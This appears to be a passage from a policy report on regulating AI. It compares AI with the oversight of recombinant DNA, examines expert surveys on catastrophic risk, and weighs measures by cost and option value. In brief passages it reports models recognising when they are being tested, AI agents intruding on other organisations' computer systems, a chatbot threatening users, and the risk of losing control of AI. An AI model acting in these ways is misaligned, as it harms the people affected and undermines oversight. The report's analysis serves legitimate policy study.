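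The committee then took on the oversight of human gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised him by restricting his grants. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that a revised RAC might review such treatments, and the committee gradually accepted the job. By 1985 a working group under Walters had written guidelines for judging proposed trials, and in 1990 NIH scientists carried out the first authorised human gene transfer. The RAC reviewed proposals in public, whereas the FDA reviewed them in private. If NIH had abolished the RAC in 1981, somebody would have had to create a new public review body just as gene therapy was becoming possible.

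As the FDA's expertise grew, NIH had less need for the RAC. In July 1996, NIH proposed abolishing it (*Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The American Society for Microbiology and others objected, and NIH kept a smaller committee without the power to approve individual trials. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which renewed concern about oversight of such research. NIH ended the RAC's gene therapy reviews in 2019 because the FDA was already doing that work, and replaced the RAC with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies.

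### Sensible precaution or false alarm?

Walters defends the early caution because scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm and knew that infectious microbes could injure laboratory workers. He estimates that it delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, adds that people can reasonably take precautions against a disaster they think unlikely. The episode also improved general laboratory safety at a time when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Berg thinks it won the public's trust because the scientists raised the alarm about their own work (*Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, 2004).

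Others describe greater drawbacks. In the preface to the memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules "hobbled" efforts to find out what the risks were. He also estimates that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. Slower research can also harm patients. At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, the Yale scientist Francis Black warned that safety precautions would delay the control of cancer and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

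Some effects lasted long after NIH relaxed its rules. Berg and Singer defend the decision to start strictly, but complain that in 1995 regulators still treated genetically engineered crops more strictly than conventionally bred ones without a good scientific reason. Walters's estimate does not include costs of this kind. Berg himself had doubts at the height of the controversy. In a 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations magazine, he said that speaking out had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

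The disagreement is mainly about what scientists could have known in 1975, and Grace found that biologists still dispute this. The sceptics at Asilomar were right about the hazard, but much of the evidence for their view came later, so the moratorium and the first rules look reasonable. The claim that the rules were needlessly burdensome is stronger for the eighteen months after Falmouth, when NIH had good evidence about K-12 but scientists still had to follow the old rules.

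### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NIH had unusual power over the researchers it regulated because most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s depended on federal money, and the threat of losing a grant was enough to make them comply. Private companies pay for most development of advanced AI, so a government would usually need legislation to gain similar control. The government could still copy NIH's flexibility by letting an agency adjust the details.

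Biologists could also measure much of the hazard by experiment. They could feed K-12 to animals, count the bacteria that survived and check whether they passed on their plasmids. The strain stayed much the same from year to year, so a test from 1977 was still useful in 1981. AI developers replace their models within months, so a reassuring test of one model may not apply to the next. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested.

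The biologists offered reassurance about accidents, not deliberate misuse. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in June 1982 the RAC decided not to add to its rules a ban on developing them, because an international treaty already prohibited it. If AI researchers agreed that systems were unlikely to escape human control, regulators would have reason to loosen the rules against that danger, but they would need separate evidence before loosening rules against using AI to build weapons.

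## Finding out what AI experts think and whether it has changed

In 1977 NIH could learn what specialists thought about the bacterium E. coli K-12 by gathering them for a workshop in Falmouth. Officials cannot do the same for AI, because tens of thousands of people work in the field and they disagree most about the gravest risks. Officials have to rely on surveys, which can seem to contradict one another even when they are accurate. For example, surveys have found that half of AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something as bad, but also that only 3 per cent name such a disaster as their main worry.

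### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of Asilomar, led all four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, for which the team wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. About 15 per cent replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team paid participants and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to answer.

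Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open-ended question. Karanam sorted the answers by topic. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a much smaller group, mostly academics, whether they agreed with a list of statements about AI.

Other researchers have questioned people who specialise in risk or forecasting. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the rest of the group answered, and answer again. Its experts included professors, government officials and corporate risk managers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its control over its own future) polled the attendees.

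The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts. The institute also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. It published the panel's estimates of catastrophic risk in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

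| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median of 5% (10% for one wording) |
| UCL (Karanam) | 3,718 researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | Malicious use 11%, misuse 10%, misinformation 9%, jobs 7%, existential risk 3% |
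| Field | 111 AI experts | Do you agree with these statements? | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say such risks are generally overstated |
| MIT, 2026 | 272 specialists in AI risk | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue? | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 people who attended | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median of 25% |
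| LEAP, May–June 2026 | The panel's AI experts | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100? | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### How wording and choice of experts change the headline

The UCL and AI Impacts figures are compatible, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity may worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam's 3 per cent is good evidence of what researchers worry about most, but weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Another 4 per cent named the alignment or control of AI, a closely related worry that Karanam counted separately.

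Surveys also define catastrophe differently. In the MIT study, a harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-wide damage to something like privacy or democratic norms. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths at today's population. LEAP's panel also considered a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion, and the median expert put the chance of AI causing it by 2050 at 62 per cent. Quoting that figure without the definition could make the panel sound much more alarmed than it is.

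MIT's figures are means, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 91 per cent, the mean is 10 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. The summit's organisers reported both a mean of 34 per cent and a median of 25 per cent.

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023 some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

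The extinction questions had a similar problem. One group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. A different group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Most researchers probably do not have a settled estimate, so an official should treat 5 per cent as meaning "small but worth taking seriously".

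Even a single survey can support opposite headlines. In Field's study, 77 per cent of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought people overstated those risks. These figures total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but a headline based on either figure alone would leave one of them out.

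Careful organisations can misread their own questions too. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that LEAP's experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Someone who expects 23 per cent of the panel to say so may be almost certain that the majority will not. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

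The choice of experts matters as much as the wording. Researchers who publish AI papers know how the systems work but may not be skilled at forecasting or know how societies respond to disasters. People who study AI catastrophe know the arguments better, but few would have chosen the subject if they thought the danger negligible. Some members of the summit's community complained that its organisers had invited people who already shared their outlook. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks were overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Learning more might make them worry more, but worried people may also be more likely to read about the subject.

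No type of expert is the right one to consult on every question, so officials should ask for results broken down by type. A single average depends on how many of each type the organisers happened to invite.

### Have the experts changed their minds?

Researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities have changed much more than their estimates of the risk of extinction. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which they thought machines would probably outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2060. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance that AI's long-term effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023.

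LEAP gives better evidence of change because it can survey the same people on the same question more than once. It first repeated a question in April and May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In summer 2025, panellists had estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74 per cent changed their forecast by no more than one point, 15 per cent raised it by more than that, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than that.

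This modest change concerns the size of AI's effects, not how harmful they will be. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The experts have had good reason to raise their forecasts. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is less impressive than it looks because it meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, but the model still reached it years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

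Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, though only slightly. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

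Todd is a member of LEAP and made several of the same mistakes, which makes the criticism more credible. But some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median 2025 forecasts of a group unusually worried about AI were mostly close. They were almost exactly right about AI scores on a very hard mathematics test, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

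An official cannot simply assume that experts who underestimated AI's abilities have also underestimated its dangers. The LEAP figures suggest how the two are connected. Suppose progress can only be slow, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe this century, or rapid, with a 10 per cent risk. An expert who gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance should put the overall risk at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 per cent. If the expert raises that chance to one in two, the estimate rises to 6 per cent, even though the expert's view of how dangerous rapid progress would be has not changed. If AI progress stalled and the expert came to think rapid progress less likely, the estimate would fall.

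### When a change is only noise

A survey result can change by chance even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 40 per cent of 250 randomly chosen respondents say they are concerned about AI, and a second survey of 250 different people gives another figure. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies from one random sample to the next, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents:

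- For one survey, it is √(0.4 × 0.6/250) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.
- For the difference between two surveys, both of which vary by chance, it is √2 × 3.1 = 4.4 points.
- Statisticians usually look for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.96 × 4.4, or about 9 points.

An official could therefore be fairly confident that opinion had changed only if the second survey found fewer than 31 per cent or more than 49 per cent concerned. Chance could easily produce a rise from 40 to 46 per cent, which a newspaper might call a "surge".

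A difference of less than 9 points between two surveys of this size doesn't show that expert opinion has stayed the same. If opinion really had moved by 9 points, the surveys would fail to detect the change about half the time.

Larger surveys can detect smaller changes. With 2,778 respondents each time, a difference of about 2.6 points would be enough. Asking the same people twice also helps, because fixed differences in their outlooks cancel out. If their answers on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.7, the difference needed falls from 9 points to about 5.

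### When the wrong people answer

The calculation above assumes that respondents are a random sample of the field. In surveys of AI researchers they seldom are, because most of the people invited do not answer.

Suppose that 25 per cent of a field is concerned about AI. Concerned people answer a survey 20 per cent of the time, because they care about the subject, and everyone else answers 10 per cent of the time. If organisers invite 1,000 people, 50 of the 250 concerned people reply, as do 75 of the other 750. So 40 per cent of respondents (50 of 125) are concerned, although the true figure for the field is 25 per cent.

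Inviting 100,000 people would still give 40 per cent, with a smaller margin of error that made the wrong answer look more certain. The bias can also understate concern. If concerned people answered half as often as others, perhaps because their employers discouraged it, the survey would show only 14 per cent.

Changes in response rates can also create a false trend. If concerned experts grew tired of surveys and their response rate fell from 20 to 15 per cent while everyone else's stayed the same, the share of respondents reporting concern would drop from 40 to 33 per cent. An official might think concern was fading when experts' views had not changed.

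AI Impacts has tried to find out whether this explains its results. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. Some sceptics do refuse to take part, and an informal poll suggested that they might make up a tenth of non-respondents. If so, they would be 8.5 per cent of the field, since 85 per cent of the people contacted did not respond. If all of these sceptics would have answered below 5 per cent, the share of the field answering 5 per cent or more would be about 46 per cent, compared with about half of respondents. This small correction assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered.

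AI Impacts also points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent. A low response rate leaves more room for bias but does not mean the results are biased, and AI Impacts is not a neutral judge because it runs a rival survey.

### Classing an apparent shift

When an official hears that experts have become more or less worried, a few checks can show what kind of change it is:

1. Find out whether the same people answered the same question both times. If not, compare the wording, the invitations and the response rates.
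2. Check whether the change is larger than sampling noise.
3. Look for new evidence between the two dates, such as an accident, an experiment or a failed forecast. If there is none, the news may only be that new people are speaking.
4. Find out who pays the speakers and the survey's organisers, and what they would gain if the public believed them.
5. See whether independent groups moved in the same direction, especially groups with different funders or opposite interests.

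If the same people changed their answers after new evidence, and independent groups did too, experts are probably either agreeing more strongly or becoming less concerned, and officials should adjust the rules to match. If only people with a stake in the outcome have changed their answers, officials should keep the rules and investigate. If the change is small enough to be random variation, they should record it and ask the question again.

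For the third check, it helps to know what experts disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure, and seldom about present facts. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding suggests that evidence on whether people can detect and reverse a serious failure should count for more than a model passing one more exam, because it bears directly on the dispute.

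The events of late 2026 make a good test. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September a researcher resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, and a former colleague there put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half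 of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

There was new evidence as well as new speakers. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems in the months before. These incidents are evidence about whether companies can control their systems. But most of the speakers work for AI companies, and the petition has no earlier version for comparison. Hendrix also collected polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls measure public rather than expert opinion, and each pollster worded the question differently.

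The November survey may not show a change. In Field's survey, published in January 2025, 42 per cent of experts already wanted people to build human-beating AI "eventually, but not soon", and another 7 per cent wanted it never built. The questions differ, but 49 per cent then and "more than half" now could easily reflect the same opinion. Experts may well be growing more concerned, but a repeat of LEAP's catastrophe questions would be much better evidence than any of these announcements. An official should apply the same standard if a group of well-known researchers announces next year that the danger has passed.

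### Which claims are safe from reversal?

Some scientific claims are so well established that a planner need not prepare for their reversal. In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will last if the scientific community that studies it is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these conditions. The test is meant for outsiders, who can look for signs of agreement without judging the evidence themselves.

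Critics have found the 95 per cent criterion hard to apply. It does not specify how much diversity is enough or what kind. Scientists of different nationalities may have had the same training and think alike. An outsider may not know which conferences and journals represent the relevant community, and the number of papers on a subject is a poor measure of their quality. Nobody polled the scientists of the nineteenth century, so historians have to judge whether 95 per cent of them agreed, and knowing which theories later failed could influence that judgement.

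Claims about catastrophic AI risk fall far short of expert consensus, even on a generous reading. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. There is no consensus that AI poses no such danger either, since about half of the respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more. The strongest agreement in Field's survey was that technical researchers should be concerned, which 77 per cent believed, but that is a judgement about priorities, not a factual claim. It is also unclear who belongs to the relevant community, since a group of only machine-learning researchers would leave out people who study power grids, epidemics or governments.

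The test is too strict for deciding when governments should act. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The claim that people are the main cause of global warming would have failed the test in the 2014 survey, where agreement was about 90 per cent. Planners can instead use the test to decide how much a rule should provide for a reversal of the science. Rules that rest on claims meeting the standard need little such provision, but rules about catastrophic AI risk need provisions for both tightening and loosening them.

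### Are companies manufacturing doubt about AI's harms?

Some critics think AI companies are repeating the tobacco companies' campaign. The companies would gain from delay, they fund much of the research, and they hold evidence outsiders cannot see. The critics have in mind conduct like the undisclosed company ties behind the 2024 article on evidence-based policy and Microsoft's silence about why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the climate scepticism that delayed policy, but warns that undue alarm could cause harm.

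This evidence shows that companies have a motive and sometimes fail to disclose information. It is much weaker than the evidence against the tobacco companies, whose own papers describe a plan to create doubt. Many people who doubt the gravest risks are academics, and their reasons, such as the lack of past cases for estimating probabilities, deserve answers regardless of who repeats them.

The surveys allow a rough check. If companies were persuading their own researchers that AI was safe, people in industry should be less worried than academics. Karanam found that the share who worried most about existential risk, 3 per cent, was about the same in both groups. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27 out of 5. But only 18 respondents worked in industry, and the gap is about one standard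 error, which chance could easily produce.

The check can miss a company that publicly disputes what its own scientists have found. Exxon's scientists projected global warming accurately while the company's advertisements cast doubt on it, so a survey of those scientists would not have exposed the problem. An official who suspects an AI company of manufacturing doubt should compare its internal test results and its researchers' papers with what its lobbyists tell legislators.

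### Are people manufacturing alarm about extinction?

One version of the reverse accusation is that the surveys exaggerate the risks of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and treats AI as a threat to human survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, saying that vague questions about extinction served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Margaret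 Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts did not invite authors from conferences on AI ethics.

Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers take extinction seriously, and that her colleagues hold varied views. She has written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction. AI Impacts adds that because funding for such surveys is easy to find, it has little reason to please any particular funder.

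The critics are right about the wording, and AI Impacts' own experiments show how much it matters. The funding explains less of the result. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as the rest, which is hard to explain if committed activists produced the result. More than half of respondents also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. This counts against the idea that researchers who take extinction seriously overlook present problems, though it does not show whether politicians do.

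Another version of the accusation is that companies exaggerate the danger for profit. Talk of catastrophe makes a product sound powerful, and strict rules could shut out smaller rivals. Governments have made a similar charge. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that when several American AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic". President Trump, who rejected a slowdown, blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. Both governments have a stake in the matter, since China and the United States are competing to lead in AI.

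A coordinated slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage. But it would also delay their products, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for something that could cost them money. A stronger reply is that the worry predates the companies' present interests, though their recent statements may have amplified it. In 2016, before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI had a commercial product, the median AI researcher already gave a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

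Both accusations could be true. A company could play down the harm its current products do to avoid lawsuits, while talking up the danger of future ones to attract investors. Officials can ask for evidence without first settling which motive is at work. A company should have to hand over the test results behind its claims, whether it is warning legislators about catastrophe or assuring them its models are safe.

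## Choosing measures that hold up under either view

Surveys can show officials roughly what experts think about AI, but they will not produce an estimate of the danger that everyone accepts. Some rules are worth adopting under most of the estimates that experts defend, and others only under the highest ones, so officials can decide part of the policy while experts still disagree.

### The break-even chance

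A measure is worth having if the loss it prevents in an average year is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance that the harm happens in any one year without the measure, e is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and L is the loss if the harm happens. C is the yearly cost, including any benefits people go without because of the measure. The measure breaks even when p equals C/(e × L), and it is worth its cost if the true chance is higher than that.

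Suppose an AI disaster would cost $400 billion, and a government is considering two rules. One requires developers to get a licence before they release a powerful model, and the other only requires them to report incidents. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

| | Licensing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | 2 | 0.05 |
| Share of harm prevented (e) | 25% | 2% |
| Loss prevented if the disaster would have happened (e × L) | 100 | 8 |
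| Break-even chance | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Net benefit if the yearly chance is 5% | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Net benefit if the yearly chance is 1% | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 |

If the accepted estimate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, licensing is no longer worthwhile, and reporting is only just worthwhile. If it falls below 0.6 per cent, neither is. An official whose advisers estimate the chance at between 1 and 5 per cent can therefore adopt the reporting rule at once and limit the debate to licensing.

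But a rule that prevents little harm has to be very cheap. If vague definitions forced companies to report thousands of trivial faults, raising the cost from $50 million to $200 million, the reporting rule would break even at 2.5 per cent, higher than the figure for licensing.

Surveys about human extinction are the wrong source for p. The median AI researcher's answer of 5 per cent has no time limit, whereas p is a yearly chance. Spread evenly over 20 years, 5 per cent is about 0.26 per cent a year, and over a century it is about 0.05 per cent. Extinction is also far worse than a $400 billion disaster, and probably less likely. Some respondents may have assumed that governments would regulate AI, whereas p is the chance of such a disaster if they don't. A usable survey question would specify the size of the loss, the period and the rules in force.

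### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The break-even rule treats each year as a fresh decision. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, which a government can easily drop, but some decisions permanently rule out other options. Economists have worked out how the prospect of learning more should affect such decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that when an activity might do irreversible damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

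OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with the example of a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. In a simplified version, clearing the forest now brings benefits of 200. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material and 60 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so preserving is worth 190 on average, and an ordinary comparison favours clearing.

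But a government that waits can find out what the forest contains. If the contents are valuable, it keeps the forest and gets 320. If not, it clears it late and gets 140, because it has lost some years of crops. Waiting is therefore worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230 on average, or 30 more than clearing at once. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value, or option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a choice benefits a decision-maker only if they would learn something by waiting.

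Both camps in the AI debate can use this argument. Regulation can be hard to undo, which favours waiting before setting up a licensing system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that early governance choices can create lasting path dependencies, meaning that later decisions have to build on them. Strict rules for genetically engineered crops, for example, outlasted most biologists' worries about gene splicing. But harm can also be hard to undo, which favours acting early. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and people might never regain control of a system once they had lost it.

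Economists found the same conflict in pollution policy. According to *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, the sunk costs of regulation are a reason for a later or weaker policy, and the lasting damage from pollution is a reason for an earlier or stronger one. The OECD chapter similarly says that a government that waits for better science on global warming avoids costs it could never recover, but warming continues in the meantime.

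Option value is therefore not a general argument for or against early regulation, but it does make measures more valuable if they produce information and leave both choices open. In the table above, the reporting rule's only benefit is the harm it prevents directly. Suppose officials see a one-in-four chance that the danger is 5 per cent a year and a three-in-four chance that it is close to zero. The average is 1.25 per cent, too low to justify licensing, which would lose $0.75 billion a year.

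If a year of incident reports would show which case is true, officials could license only if the danger was real, gaining $3 billion a year in that case. The chance of that is one in four, so the expected gain is $0.75 billion a year, fifteen times the cost of reporting. Even if the reports had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the answer, the expected gain would be $0.075 billion, still more than the $0.05 billion cost. This assumes that officials would act on what they learned.

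### How much danger each measure needs

The table below orders the main proposals for AI from those that depend least on the level of danger to those that depend most.

| Measure | Main cost | If the danger proves small | If the danger proves large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting whistleblowers | Handling false or trivial complaints | Few people need it | Staff can reveal what a company hides |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork, and officials to read it | The record supports looser rules | Officials get earlier warning |
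| Documenting tests and safeguards | Staff time; some risk to trade secrets | Modest waste | Officials can compare companies and see what each knew |
| Government testing capacity | Salaries and computing power | Testers can confirm that models are safe | Officials have people able to enforce stricter rules |
| Societal resilience | Possibly large public spending | It still protects against ordinary hackers and epidemics | It limits many harms but may not help against a permanent loss of control |
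| Licensing | Delay for developers, especially small ones | Mostly waste, and hard to dismantle | It can keep a dangerous model off the market |
| A pause in development | Lost or postponed benefits of AI | A very large loss | It buys time, if rivals also stop |

The order is approximate, because a badly written documentation rule could cost more than a light licence.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues propose a test of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for measures that address the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Under their test, a measure should be cheap or useful even if the danger proves unlikely. It should also target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at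 a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. If an AI disaster would cost $400 billion and had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, CAISI would justify that budget by preventing about 2 per cent of the expected harm. They also support bills in Congress that would protect whistleblowers and make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But they would limit compulsory disclosure to how companies manage risk, and wouldn't require them to publish the science behind their models' progress.

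In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. This would require reporting duties, testing programmes, secure ways of sharing information and definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost. The work has to begin early because institutions take years to build. They think optimists and pessimists can agree to build this capacity even if they would use it differently.

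### How much evidence should a government need?

Much of the public argument about AI rules has concerned how much evidence should come first. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* during the fight over California's AI safety bill. They argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of the risks, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of them could do more harm than good. They also noted that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act.

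Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

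The two groups therefore largely agree that costly rules need more evidence, though neither says how much is enough. One answer is the break-even rule, under which officials need good reason to believe that the chance of harm is above C/(e × L). That takes substantial evidence for a rule that is costly or would be hard to withdraw, and much less for a cheap reporting duty.

They differ more over whether the evidence will appear without legal pressure. Casper and colleagues think it won't, because companies choose what to disclose and lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opponent could use the documents in court. So they would require developers to document their tests, safeguards and incidents, and let courts compare a company's records with those of its peers. They add that a lack of accidents can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger*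 had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

The biases described above all make AI look safer than it is. Evidence could also err the other way, since people who look for dangerous behaviour in AI models often do so because they expect to find it, and startling results attract more attention than dull ones. This strengthens the case for compulsory reporting, because if every large developer has to report on the same terms, officials also learn about the years when little happened.

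Casper and colleagues list 15 such evidence-seeking measures, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing use and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and Britain only one, a government testing institute. They answer the complaint that the measures would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. This is a fair answer for the largest companies but not for small ones, so they also defend limiting the rules to systems above a threshold of cost or computing power. They argue that a poorly chosen threshold would do little harm because the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork.

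The other objection is that reporting duties would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that it was needed, but governments also change rules for reasons unrelated to evidence, as the EPA did when it repealed the endangerment finding. A government that wanted to control AI companies for political reasons would find a register of their models useful. Fist and Khan take this danger more seriously when they warn against creating regulators that someone could misuse. A law can reduce the danger by limiting what officials may do with the information.

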